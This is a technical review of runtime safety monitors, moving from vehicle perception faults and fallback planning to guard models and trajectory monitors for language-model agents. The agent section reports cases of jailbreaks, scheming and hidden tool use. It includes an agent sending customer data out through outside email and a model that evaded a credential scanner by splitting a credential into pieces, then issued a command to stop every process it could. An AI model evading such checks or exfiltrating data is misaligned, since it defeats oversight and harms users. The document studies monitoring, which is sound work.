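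The alarm threshold has to be lower than 0.8 because the learned controller can increase |x| between checks. Its most harmful action takes |x| from 0.68 to 0.798, which the fallback can only just correct. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm as soon as |x| passes 0.68.

### Planning so that a fallback remains possible

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the dynamics to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) adapt MPC for systems whose camera-based state estimates may suddenly become useless. They assume that a simpler measurement, such as speed from wheel sensors, stays correct, although it isn't enough to work out the full state.

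No fallback is safe everywhere. A delivery drone that loses its vision can land safely in some places, but not on a busy road. Sinha and colleagues therefore define a recovery set, a set of safe states where the system can stay using only the simpler measurement, despite any disturbance within known limits. For example, a drone that has landed in a field doesn't need to detect obstacles, and an aircraft that has stopped on the runway doesn't need to find the centreline.

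Engineers also choose how large an estimation error the controller should tolerate. Any larger error counts as a perception fault. At each step, the controller then solves one optimisation problem with these parts:

1. It makes a normal plan for the task, using the current state estimate.
2. It makes a fallback plan that uses only the simpler measurement.
3. It computes every state the fallback plan could lead to, allowing for all tolerable errors and disturbances. All of these states must be safe, and the plan must end inside the recovery set.
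4. Both plans must begin with the same action, which the controller carries out.

Because the first action is shared, the system can still follow the fallback plan one step later. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the controller carries out the rest of that plan without a new estimate from the camera. If there is no alarm, the rest of that plan, followed by staying in the recovery set, is still a valid fallback. The optimisation problem therefore has a solution at every step, provided it had one at the start and no fault has gone undetected.

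This can slow the system down even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the vehicle above is driving towards a wall at 10 metres per second and needs its camera to make a turn before the wall. It plans every half-second, and its distance estimate is accurate to within 1 metre. It would travel 5 metres in one more step at full speed and then need 10 metres to brake. Allowing 1 metre for error, it must start to slow down once the estimated distance falls below 16 metres. A planner that assumed the camera was reliable could keep its speed until the turn.

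### Calibrating the monitor on perception faults

The safety proof requires an alarm no later than the first perception fault. Sinha and colleagues use a novelty score as the alarm signal and set its threshold in three steps:

1. Run the system in the conditions where it will operate, with a supervisor that knows the true state and starts the fallback at the first fault.
2. For each run that had a fault, record the novelty score at the time of the first fault.
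3. Set the threshold so that only a small share δ of these scores falls below it.

Suppose 39 runs had a fault and the monitor raises an alarm when the score is above the fourth lowest of the 39. The ranking argument used for the earlier conformal thresholds shows that the score at a new run's first fault is too low to trigger an alarm in 4 cases out of 40, so the miss rate is 10 per cent. The paper's general bound for n recorded faults is δ + 1/(n + 1), which is 12.5 per cent here. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 5 per cent requires at least 20 recorded faults, and 1 per cent requires at least 100.

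This threshold limits misses, as does the threshold of the tube-trained runway classifier. Its guarantee covers a whole run, unlike the standard conformal guarantee for forecasts. This is possible because only the first fault matters. Once that fault triggers an alarm, the fallback no longer uses the camera.

The guarantee holds however poor the novelty score is, but a poor score causes more false alarms. If the score were unrelated to perception errors, a monitor that caught 90 per cent of faults would also raise an alarm at about 90 per cent of ordinary steps. Using a novelty score this way is sound because the calibration measures how the score relates to errors instead of assuming a relation.

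### What the safety guarantee assumes

Putting the planner and the monitor together gives

P(safe for the whole run) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D

where D is the total variation distance between conditions at the first fault in calibration and in use. D is zero if the mix of environments stays the same and engineers collect the calibration runs with the same controller and a perfect supervisor. If D is 0.2, a guarantee of 90 per cent falls to 70. Engineers generally can't measure D in advance, so the guarantee applies to conditions they have already sampled, such as rain at a known airport, and not to a hazard nobody expected.

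The guarantee also requires known dynamics, known limits on disturbances, a simpler measurement that never fails, and a valid fallback plan at the start. But it is cautious in counting every missed fault as a failure, even though the controller would survive some of them, and in treating every run as if it contained a fault. For example, if a third of runs have a fault and the monitor misses 10 per cent of those, only about 3 per cent of all runs contain a missed fault.

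### Tests on a simulated drone and aircraft

Sinha and colleagues first tested the planner on a simulated drone with a perfect monitor. In one test, the drone's vision failed while it was landing. Fallback-Safe MPC had kept a plan for flying up and away, so the drone escaped, but an ordinary planner that relied on the camera crashed it. In another test, the drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. With Fallback-Safe MPC, it slowed down before the road and crossed only when it had a plan for landing on the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the fault had to land the drone on the road.

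The aircraft test included a real detection problem. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position in the X-Plane simulator, and errors of up to 1.3 metres and 7 degrees counted as tolerable. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline. Without a monitor, it left the runway in all 20 runs in which rain began after 20 seconds. An autoencoder's reconstruction error served as the novelty score. The fallback was to brake to a stop, whereas in the earlier taxiing study the aircraft only slowed down.

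In the main test, each run had a one-in-three chance of darkness, rain, snow, blur or image noise. The researchers used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The miss rate stayed within its bound at every setting, and the false-alarm rate was close to zero even with the bound at 5 per cent. With the bound at 10 per cent, the researchers saw no violations of the safety limits. In over 80 per cent of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft, the aircraft would otherwise have failed.

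Up to a fifth of the stops were therefore unnecessary, although there were almost no false alarms. Sinha and colleagues count an alarm as false only if the run contained no perception fault, so a stop after a fault counts as correct even if the aircraft would have survived. They suggest that future work should tune monitors to detect only the faults that lead to failures.

The test conditions also suited a novelty score. The disturbances affected whole images and often harmed the network's estimates, so unusual images and large errors tended to occur together. Tests with harmless changes, such as a differently coloured runway surface, could have produced many more false alarms. The method also doesn't allow a return to normal operation after an alarm, so the aircraft stays where it stopped. The specification counts this as safe, but on a real runway a stationary aircraft may block other aircraft.

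### Alternatives to an emergency stop

Finding a good fallback can take longer than the time available after an alarm. The vision-language model that judged robot rollouts in an earlier section took 14 seconds to answer, which would be far too slow for a moving vehicle. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that does this work in advance. During normal flight, slow models identify possible landing places, such as roofs, and hazards, such as construction work or hot surfaces. The system stores the results, and a fast planner uses them when the monitor raises an alarm.

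Sometimes the system can correct the faulty estimate and continue operating. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested this in 54 simulated driving scenarios. The car completed all of them safely with perfect perception, but only 9 with learned perception. Correcting the estimates during operation kept those 9 safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe. In the remaining 12, the perception errors didn't fit the error model that the researchers had built from data, so the method's guarantee did not apply.

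Robots can also have several fallbacks. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes four, which the robot tries in order when no proposed action passes the safety check: stopping safely, reversing to its last state with an acceptable action, searching for a new plan with more candidates, and asking a human to take control.

The last resort often has weaker evidence behind it than the other options. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that checks recovery manoeuvres before using them and brakes if none passes. The paper acknowledges that this braking does not have to pass the same check. Braking may well be the best choice available, but on a motorway it could cause a rear-end collision.

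### What false alarms cost

Even a monitor with low error rates will produce mostly false alarms if danger is rare. If a share π of cases is unsafe, then

share of alarms that are true = π(1 − miss rate) / [π(1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

In the driving study by Farid and colleagues, the cost-based monitor had a false-alarm rate of 8.4 per cent and a miss rate of 7.9 per cent, while the likelihood monitor had rates of 45.9 and 24.5 per cent. The table applies these rates to 100,000 cases, first with 3.5 per cent of cases harmful, as in the study, and then with a hypothetical 0.1 per cent.

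| Unsafe cases | Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Cost-based | 3,220 | 8,110 | 28% |
| 3.5% | Likelihood | 2,640 | 44,290 | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | Cost-based | 92 | 8,390 | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | Likelihood | 76 | 45,850 | 0.16% |

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that both error rates stay the same when unsafe cases become rarer. That may not be true, because ordinary driving may contain fewer near-misses that confuse a monitor, and engineers could choose a different threshold.

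If the rates carried over, the cost-based monitor would raise about 91 false alarms for every true one at the lower share, and the likelihood monitor about 600. At one case every ten seconds, the cost-based monitor would raise about 30 false alarms per hour. The cost-based monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8.4 to about 0.09 per cent, with no increase in misses, for half of its alarms to be true.

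Whether this is acceptable depends on the response. A car that made an emergency stop 30 times an hour would be unusable, but calculating a new plan that often takes very little computation. Farid and colleagues suggest using their alarm this way, so that the planner replans only when the scene develops unexpectedly.

Another suggestion is to wait for several anomalies before raising an alarm. This would remove some false alarms but delay the true ones. If the monitor checks every half-second and needs three anomalies in a row, the alarm comes a second later. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle would have to detect the danger 25 metres away instead of 15.

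### How to judge a monitor

A low miss rate does not show that a monitor's alarms prevent accidents. The best test runs the same scenario with and without the monitor and its fallback, and compares the outcomes:

| Without the monitor | With the monitor | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Safe | A failure prevented |
| Failure | Failure | A failure left |
| Safe | Failure | A failure caused by the intervention |
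| Safe | Safe, but interrupted | Lost availability |

Failures caused by the intervention can cancel out its benefit. In the table of alarms above, the cost-based monitor correctly warns of 92 unsafe cases when 0.1 per cent are unsafe. Suppose each of these warnings prevents a collision. If more than about 1.1 per cent of the 8,390 false alarms led to a collision, for example because a car behind couldn't stop, the monitor would cause more collisions than it prevented. For the likelihood monitor, the limit would be about 0.16 per cent.

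Lost availability includes unnecessary stops, slower driving and unfinished tasks. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends that developers report both the collision rate and how often the robot uses each fallback, because a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping is not useful.

Lead time, the time between the alarm and the failure, should be compared with the time the fallback needs. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether a walking robot will fall after a push. In simulation, it predicted every eventual fall and raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or gentle pushes. Under the strongest pushes, its confident predictions came an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. The share of failures with enough lead time is more useful than this average,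 because many falls could still be too quick for a protective movement that took 0.5 seconds.

### When a better controller makes its monitor less effective

These measures also depend on the controller. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) shows that training a controller further can make its monitor less effective and even make the whole vehicle less safe.

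The researchers trained a driving controller in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages. Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which varied the route, the traffic and the random events. The monitor was a conventional program that used laser measurements to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. The researchers recorded each drive without the monitor, then replayed it to find out whether emergency braking would have prevented the crash. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This is close to the 1.9-second minimum warning that the formula above gives for the car's top speed of 50 kilometres per hour, with the same reaction time and braking as before.

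The table compares the second and fifth versions, called C2 and C5. Coverage is the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
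| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

C5 crashed less often than C2 in all four conditions without the monitor, but more often in all four with it. In normal traffic, C2 would have had 50 crashes per 100 kilometres without the monitor, which prevented 38 of them and left 12. C5 would have had only 29, but the monitor prevented about 16.5 of those and left 12.5. The extra training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway.

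An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage with C2 and assumed it was the same for C5 would expect 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four conditions. The actual average was 0.174. Safety therefore can't be calculated from separate tests of the controller and the monitor, and Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the two together after every change to the controller.

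The result shows that this problem can occur, but not that it is common. The simulated car was very unsafe, and the difference in normal traffic could be due to chance. C5 with the monitor was also much safer than the first version with the monitor, so training did help overall. The researchers also note that the monitor could not cause accidents in their set-up. It gave false alarms on between 0.4 and 1 per cent of frames, or one every 10 to 25 seconds on average at ten frames per second. On a real road, braking each time would have been a serious hazard.

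### Requirements for an out-of-distribution detector

If a novelty detector is part of a safety system, engineers need to state what it has to achieve. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, propose four requirements. They start from the system's operational domain and from a network that can report that it is uncertain:

1. The detector accepts only inputs inside the specified operational domain.
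2. If the network reports that it is uncertain, this counts as a correct output.
3. When the network is certain, its error rate is below a set limit.
4. If the network is uncertain about an input, the detector rejects that input.

The first and last requirements apply to the detector itself, and engineers can test them separately. The researchers argue that the usual calibration measures are not enough. When a well-calibrated network makes predictions with 60 per cent confidence, for example, 60 per cent of them are right, but the network may still be wrong far too often. A safety argument needs evidence that the error rate is low on the inputs the detector accepts.

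Statistical tests can provide this evidence, but they need a lot of data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 independent accepted inputs with no errors, and successive frames from one trip are not independent. Cheng and colleagues suggest collecting data from a fleet over a long period, including conditions outside the operational domain. For example, a manufacturer could first sell the sensors in a driver-assistance system, which people would use in all kinds of conditions.

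One proposed way to measure certainty without relying on the network's own confidence is to make small random changes to an input and check whether the predictions stay correct. The operational domain should also be defined by features that a detector can recognise, such as weather. A detector is unlikely to be able to tell from an image whether a car is in Munich or another German city.

These requirements are useful but incomplete. They also need to limit lost availability, because a detector that rejected every input would meet both of the detector requirements. Counting "uncertain" as a correct output makes sense only if the system can respond to it safely. For example, the taxiing aircraft's network would meet its requirement by outputting "uncertain" even when the aircraft could no longer stay on the runway.

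### Novelty detection as one layer of a safety system

Hodge and colleagues describe novelty detection as vital but only one part of monitoring. They also recommend checking the sensors, the operating context, the flow of data, the model's speed and outputs, and the system as a whole. This seems right to me, because a novelty detector can check whether conditions still resemble those in which engineers tested the system, which a trajectory monitor usually can't do.

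A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, holds only under stated conditions. Trajectory monitors also depend on such conditions. A novelty score can indicate when the absence of an alarm from these monitors is only weak evidence of safety, as with the yellow runway lines in the earlier taxiing study.

Novelty detectors can also find changes that are too slow to cause an immediate alarm. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse, which a robot must detect at once, with plants growing around a farm robot over a season. As the plants grow, each image may look nearly normal although the distribution of images has shifted. The right response is to collect new data, retrain the model and the detector, and update the safety case.

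These uses call for different responses, and one reasonable arrangement is:

| Signal | What it suggests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A single unusual input | Estimates and forecasts may be unreliable | Slow down, allow larger margins, save the data |
| Conditions outside the operational domain | The safety case no longer applies | Make a planned stop or hand over to a person |
| A forecast with too little margin | A failure may be seconds away | Start the fallback immediately |
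| A gradual shift over many inputs | The training data are out of date | Retrain and test the whole system again |

If every signal triggered the brakes directly, the car would brake for each signal's false alarms. With the two monitors from the driving study, the false-alarm rate would be at least 45.9 per cent, even if the cost-based monitor raised no false alarms. A novelty score can still trigger a safe response directly if engineers have calibrated it against perception faults, as in Fallback-Safe MPC, and if false alarms are rare enough in the conditions where the system operates.

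Several layers of protection help only if they don't fail together. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of failures, both will miss only 1 per cent when their misses are unrelated, but 10 per cent when they always miss the same ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can repeat the planner's mistake if both use the same faulty camera, map or internal representation. It recommends that developers report which sensors the backup system depends on, its maximum delay and how much control it has over the machine.

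## Unusual text and harmful action in language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a program lets it call tools, such as a file editor or an email account, and returns the results to it as more text. Developers check such agents with novelty scores, text classifiers, and monitors that track the sequence of actions. Some lessons from aircraft and cars apply to these agents only by analogy.

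### How an agent's actions become its inputs

A language-model agent operates in a closed loop, as the taxiing aircraft does. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes how the agent observes the current state at each step and takes an action, which shapes what it observes next. For example, an agent might misread an error message and delete a line from a settings file. When it runs the program again, it gets a new error caused by its own edit, and it may respond with a worse edit.

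Alarming text doesn't always lead to a harmful action. *StepGuard* (2026) gives an example in which the agent's context contains malicious intent but its actions remain safe, so it labels the behaviour and the source of risk separately. *AgentDoG* (2026) likewise counts an agent as safe if it ignores a malicious instruction.

Ordinary text can also lead to harm. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. In steps that each look like normal office work, the agent searches the records, reads customers' emails, saves the data to a file and sends the summary, with the raw customer data included, through an outside email service.

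### What a vehicle has and an agent lacks

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, describe an agent in control-theory terms, with a world state, dynamics, text observations and a margin that measures the distance from failure. In one example, a shopping assistant must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. With a balance of 1,500 and costs of 1,200, the margin is 300, and a purchase of 400 would reduce it to −100. They train a value function on such margins, much like the best-control value function for vehicles, and a policy that replaces unsafe actions. They report that in simulated driving, shopping and driver assistance, monitors trained on outcomes were more accurate than ones trained on labelled text.

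In those simulations, the researchers could measure the distance from failure. An agent that handles files and email usually lacks three things that the aircraft has:

| | Taxiing aircraft | Agent with files and email |
|---|---|---|
| Measured state | Position and heading | The contents of files, accounts and other people's inboxes, of which the agent sees only some text |
| Dynamics model | Equations of motion | No general equation for how a website or a colleague will respond |
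| Safety specification | Stay within 10 metres of the centreline | Depends on what the user authorised and who may see the data |

*DreamGuard* (2026) uses a learned world model in place of the missing dynamics. To test the timing of alarms, it marks the first action in each unsafe trajectory that would cause a concrete hazard. It leaves a trajectory out of the timing results if the record doesn't show clearly where that point is.

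The missing specification also makes the labels less consistent. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agent trajectories, used two language models to mark the risks independently. Their agreement was 0.756 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly good, but two people who applied the 10-metre rule to the same record of positions would agree every time.

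Without these three things, nobody can compute a backward reachable tube or a robustness value for most agents. The vehicle studies show how novelty and danger can occur separately, but they can't show how often this happens in language-model agents.

### A benchmark of unfamiliar failures

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements. Its benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), tests guard models, classifiers that estimate whether a conversation is unsafe. Existing guard models were trained on huge safety data sets, so failures that are new to them are hard to find, and any that researchers did find would probably enter the next model's training data.

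The researchers therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, that left out seven known kinds of failure:

- jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets a harmful answer;
- false claims about tools, such as saying that a playlist exists after the tool returned an error;
- hidden tool use, such as emailing a user's data to someone while checking whether 17 is a prime number;
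- insecure computer code;
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a concealed harmful aim;
- extreme flattery;
- advice that subtly pushes users to harm themselves or their interests.

The underlying language models' pretraining data may have included such text. The researchers argue that this matters little because guard models learn what counts as unsafe mainly from later training.

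They combined the guard model with two novelty scores. Perplexity measures how surprising a conversation's tokens are, on average, to a model trained on safe conversations, so it is a kind of likelihood score. The Mahalanobis distance compares the guard model's internal activity with its activity on safe training conversations. The monitor adds the scores together:

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score

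λ is the largest weight that does not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. Because the scores are added, a very high novelty score can trigger an alarm by itself, whereas the robot monitor FIPER required both of its signals to be high.

The table gives the share of conversations flagged when the threshold lets through 99 per cent of familiar safe ones. The guard model here was built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

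| Conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
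| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Harmless, in Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

The paper's own averages are higher, 38.8 per cent for the guard model alone and 45.7 per cent with both scores, because they include the familiar unsafe conversations. Either way, the improvement is about 7 or 8 percentage points.

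The guard model caught 91 per cent of familiar unsafe conversations but only 31 per cent of unfamiliar ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* found a smaller gap of the same kind in classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Their AUROC was 8.4 percentage points higher on data from the same sources as their training data than on data from unseen sources.

Neither novelty score helped much with the failures that involve tools, which are the closest to an agent's harmful actions. The researchers explain that perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so ordinary text can hide a strange part that may be the only part that matters. For example, if 980 tokens of ordinary text have an average surprise of 2 per token and a hidden 20-token tool call has an average of 6, the average over all 1,000 tokens is only 2.08.

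### How much the novelty scores add

Feng and colleagues don't report how either score performs without the guard model. Their closest result comes from asking a language model how certain it was about each conversation's safety. Used alone, this uncertainty score caught about 7 per cent of the unfamiliar failures.

They also report that a small guard model with novelty scores can match one 20 times its size. A Qwen2.5 guard model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 36.7 per cent on the paper's measure with both scores, while one with 32 billion parameters averaged 36.0 per cent without them. This did not hold for the Gemma 2 family, where the smallest guard model averaged 34.8 per cent with both scores and the largest averaged 40.4 per cent without them.

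Loosening the threshold is a simpler way to catch more. Allowing the Gemma 2 9B guard model to flag 2 per cent of familiar safe conversations instead of 1 raises its average detection rate from 38.8 to 44.1 per cent, almost as much as adding both novelty scores does. Novelty still helps at the looser threshold, where adding the Mahalanobis distance raises the average to 56.3 per cent.

More varied training data also helped. The researchers trained each guard model on six of the seven types of failure and tested it on the seventh. On average, these models caught 52 per cent of the unfamiliar failures, more than the original guard model did with any novelty score. Detection of false claims about tools rose from 0.6 to 31 per cent. Some of this improvement comes from similarities between the types of failure, especially the two that involve tools. The models still caught only 2 per cent of insecure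 code.

### Does novelty indicate harm in text?

MOOD weakens the claim that novelty is useless for safety, because the scores helped catch failures that the guard model missed. But it supports the claim that novelty alone is a poor guide to harm. With both scores, the monitor flagged 98 per cent of the harmless Swahili conversations but only 39 per cent of the unfamiliar harmful ones. Most of the alarms would be false even if equal numbers of the two arrived, and harmless novelty is probably much more common than harmful novelty in practice.

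The benchmark can't establish how closely novelty and harm are related. All seven unfamiliar failures are harmful by design, and the only harmless unfamiliar set is the Swahili one. Another harmless change, such as a new file format or an unusual hobby, could produce a much higher or lower false-alarm rate.

False alarms from a known harmless change are easy to reduce. When the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance, the share of Swahili conversations it flagged fell from 98.4 to 7.6 per cent, and the average detection rate stayed at 44.8 per cent. But someone first has to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless. Harmful Swahili conversations might then also be scored as familiar, and MOOD contains none to test this.

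MOOD also scores finished transcripts, so it doesn't show whether an alarm would have come in time to stop a tool call. Open-loop tests of driving models have a similar limitation.

### Judging one action or the whole sequence

A guard model that reads one message at a time can raise its alarm at the wrong step. In an example from *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), an agent retrieves a private history and then sends it out of the account. The guard model LlamaGuard3-8B passed its alarm threshold during the retrieval, but its score fell to 0.15 when the agent sent the data out. The paper's method reads the language model's internal activity and can score a trajectory while it is in progress. *BraveGuard* (2026) trains guard models on complete executions because the safety of an action may depend on which files the agent read earlier and what it does on the network later.

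Dhodapkar and Pishori measured the difference between the two approaches. They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 office and programming tasks in a simulated environment, which gave 357 trajectories. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated".

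The monitor then forecasts the risk from how often earlier agents moved between levels. From "mild", an agent violated the safety rules at the next step with probability 0.13, moved to "elevated" with probability 0.13 and stayed at "mild" with probability 0.74. From "elevated", the probability of a violation at the next step was 0.07. The probability of a violation within two steps of "mild" is therefore

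0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

The same calculation works for longer periods, and the researchers fitted separate probabilities for each of four kinds of task. This is a crude substitute for the missing state and dynamics. They tested it on 38 trajectories with violations and 34 without:

| Monitor | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords and tool names | 44.7% | 55.9% |
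| Language model, one action at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model, with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Forecast from risk levels | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The forecasting monitor raised an alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Giving the language model a few earlier actions made it rate both safe and unsafe trajectories as more suspicious.

However, the forecast's advantage may come from information about the type of task. Violations occurred in all 100 research and communication trajectories and 80 of the 100 data-handling ones, but in only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged all 200 trajectories in those two categories before the agent acted would catch 97 per cent of violations, with false alarms in 12 per cent of safe trajectories. This rule performs about as well as the forecasting monitor, so the test doesn't show that following the sequence of actions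 helped.

The labels also favour the forecast, because they come from the same rules as its risk levels. These rules do not depend on an email's content, so an agent that removed every private detail from a summary before sending it could still count as having violated them. A language model that correctly approved the email would then be scored as missing a violation.

### Choosing when to interrupt

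Even a monitor that reads the whole history has to interrupt at the right time. Sun and colleagues tested 16 language models as monitors on 1,139 synthetic trajectories, each of which builds up to a hazard. In one, a tool returns a warning that some files are marked as critical, and the agent later skips the confirmation step and deletes them. The monitor should interrupt at some point from the warning until just before the deletion.

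The best model, GPT-4o, interrupted within this period and named the right type of risk in 40.7 per cent of cases. It interrupted too early in 31 per cent and too late in under 1 per cent. On average, the 16 models interrupted too early in 47 per cent of cases. Stopping before any sign of danger is a false alarm in practice, even if a hazard would have followed, because the monitor had no evidence of the hazard.

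GPT-4o was also the main model that labelled the trajectories, which may have helped its score. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. When the researchers replaced words that suggest danger with neutral ones, the smaller models lost most of their ability to anticipate hazards, apparently because they had reacted to alarming words more than to what the agent was doing.

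Labelling whole trajectories as safe or unsafe is also difficult. *DriftNet* (2026) cites tests in which leading models reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of only 76.7 per cent.

### OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that its staff were using and that could work alone for long periods. In one case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a login credential, so the model split the credential into pieces that the scanner did not recognise and put them back together later. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the result.

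After incidents like this, the company paused internal access to the model. It then added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory for signs that the model is getting round a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one of them, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, which did no harm only because it happened to time out before it ran. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. The account is evidence that sequences of individually acceptable actions cause problems in real use,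 but it doesn't measure how well the monitor works.

Pausing is a better fallback for most software agents than for a moving vehicle, since a half-written report can be finished later. But Pandya and colleagues point out that refusing to act can also cause harm. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's payroll records could leave both the old and new systems unable to pay anyone.
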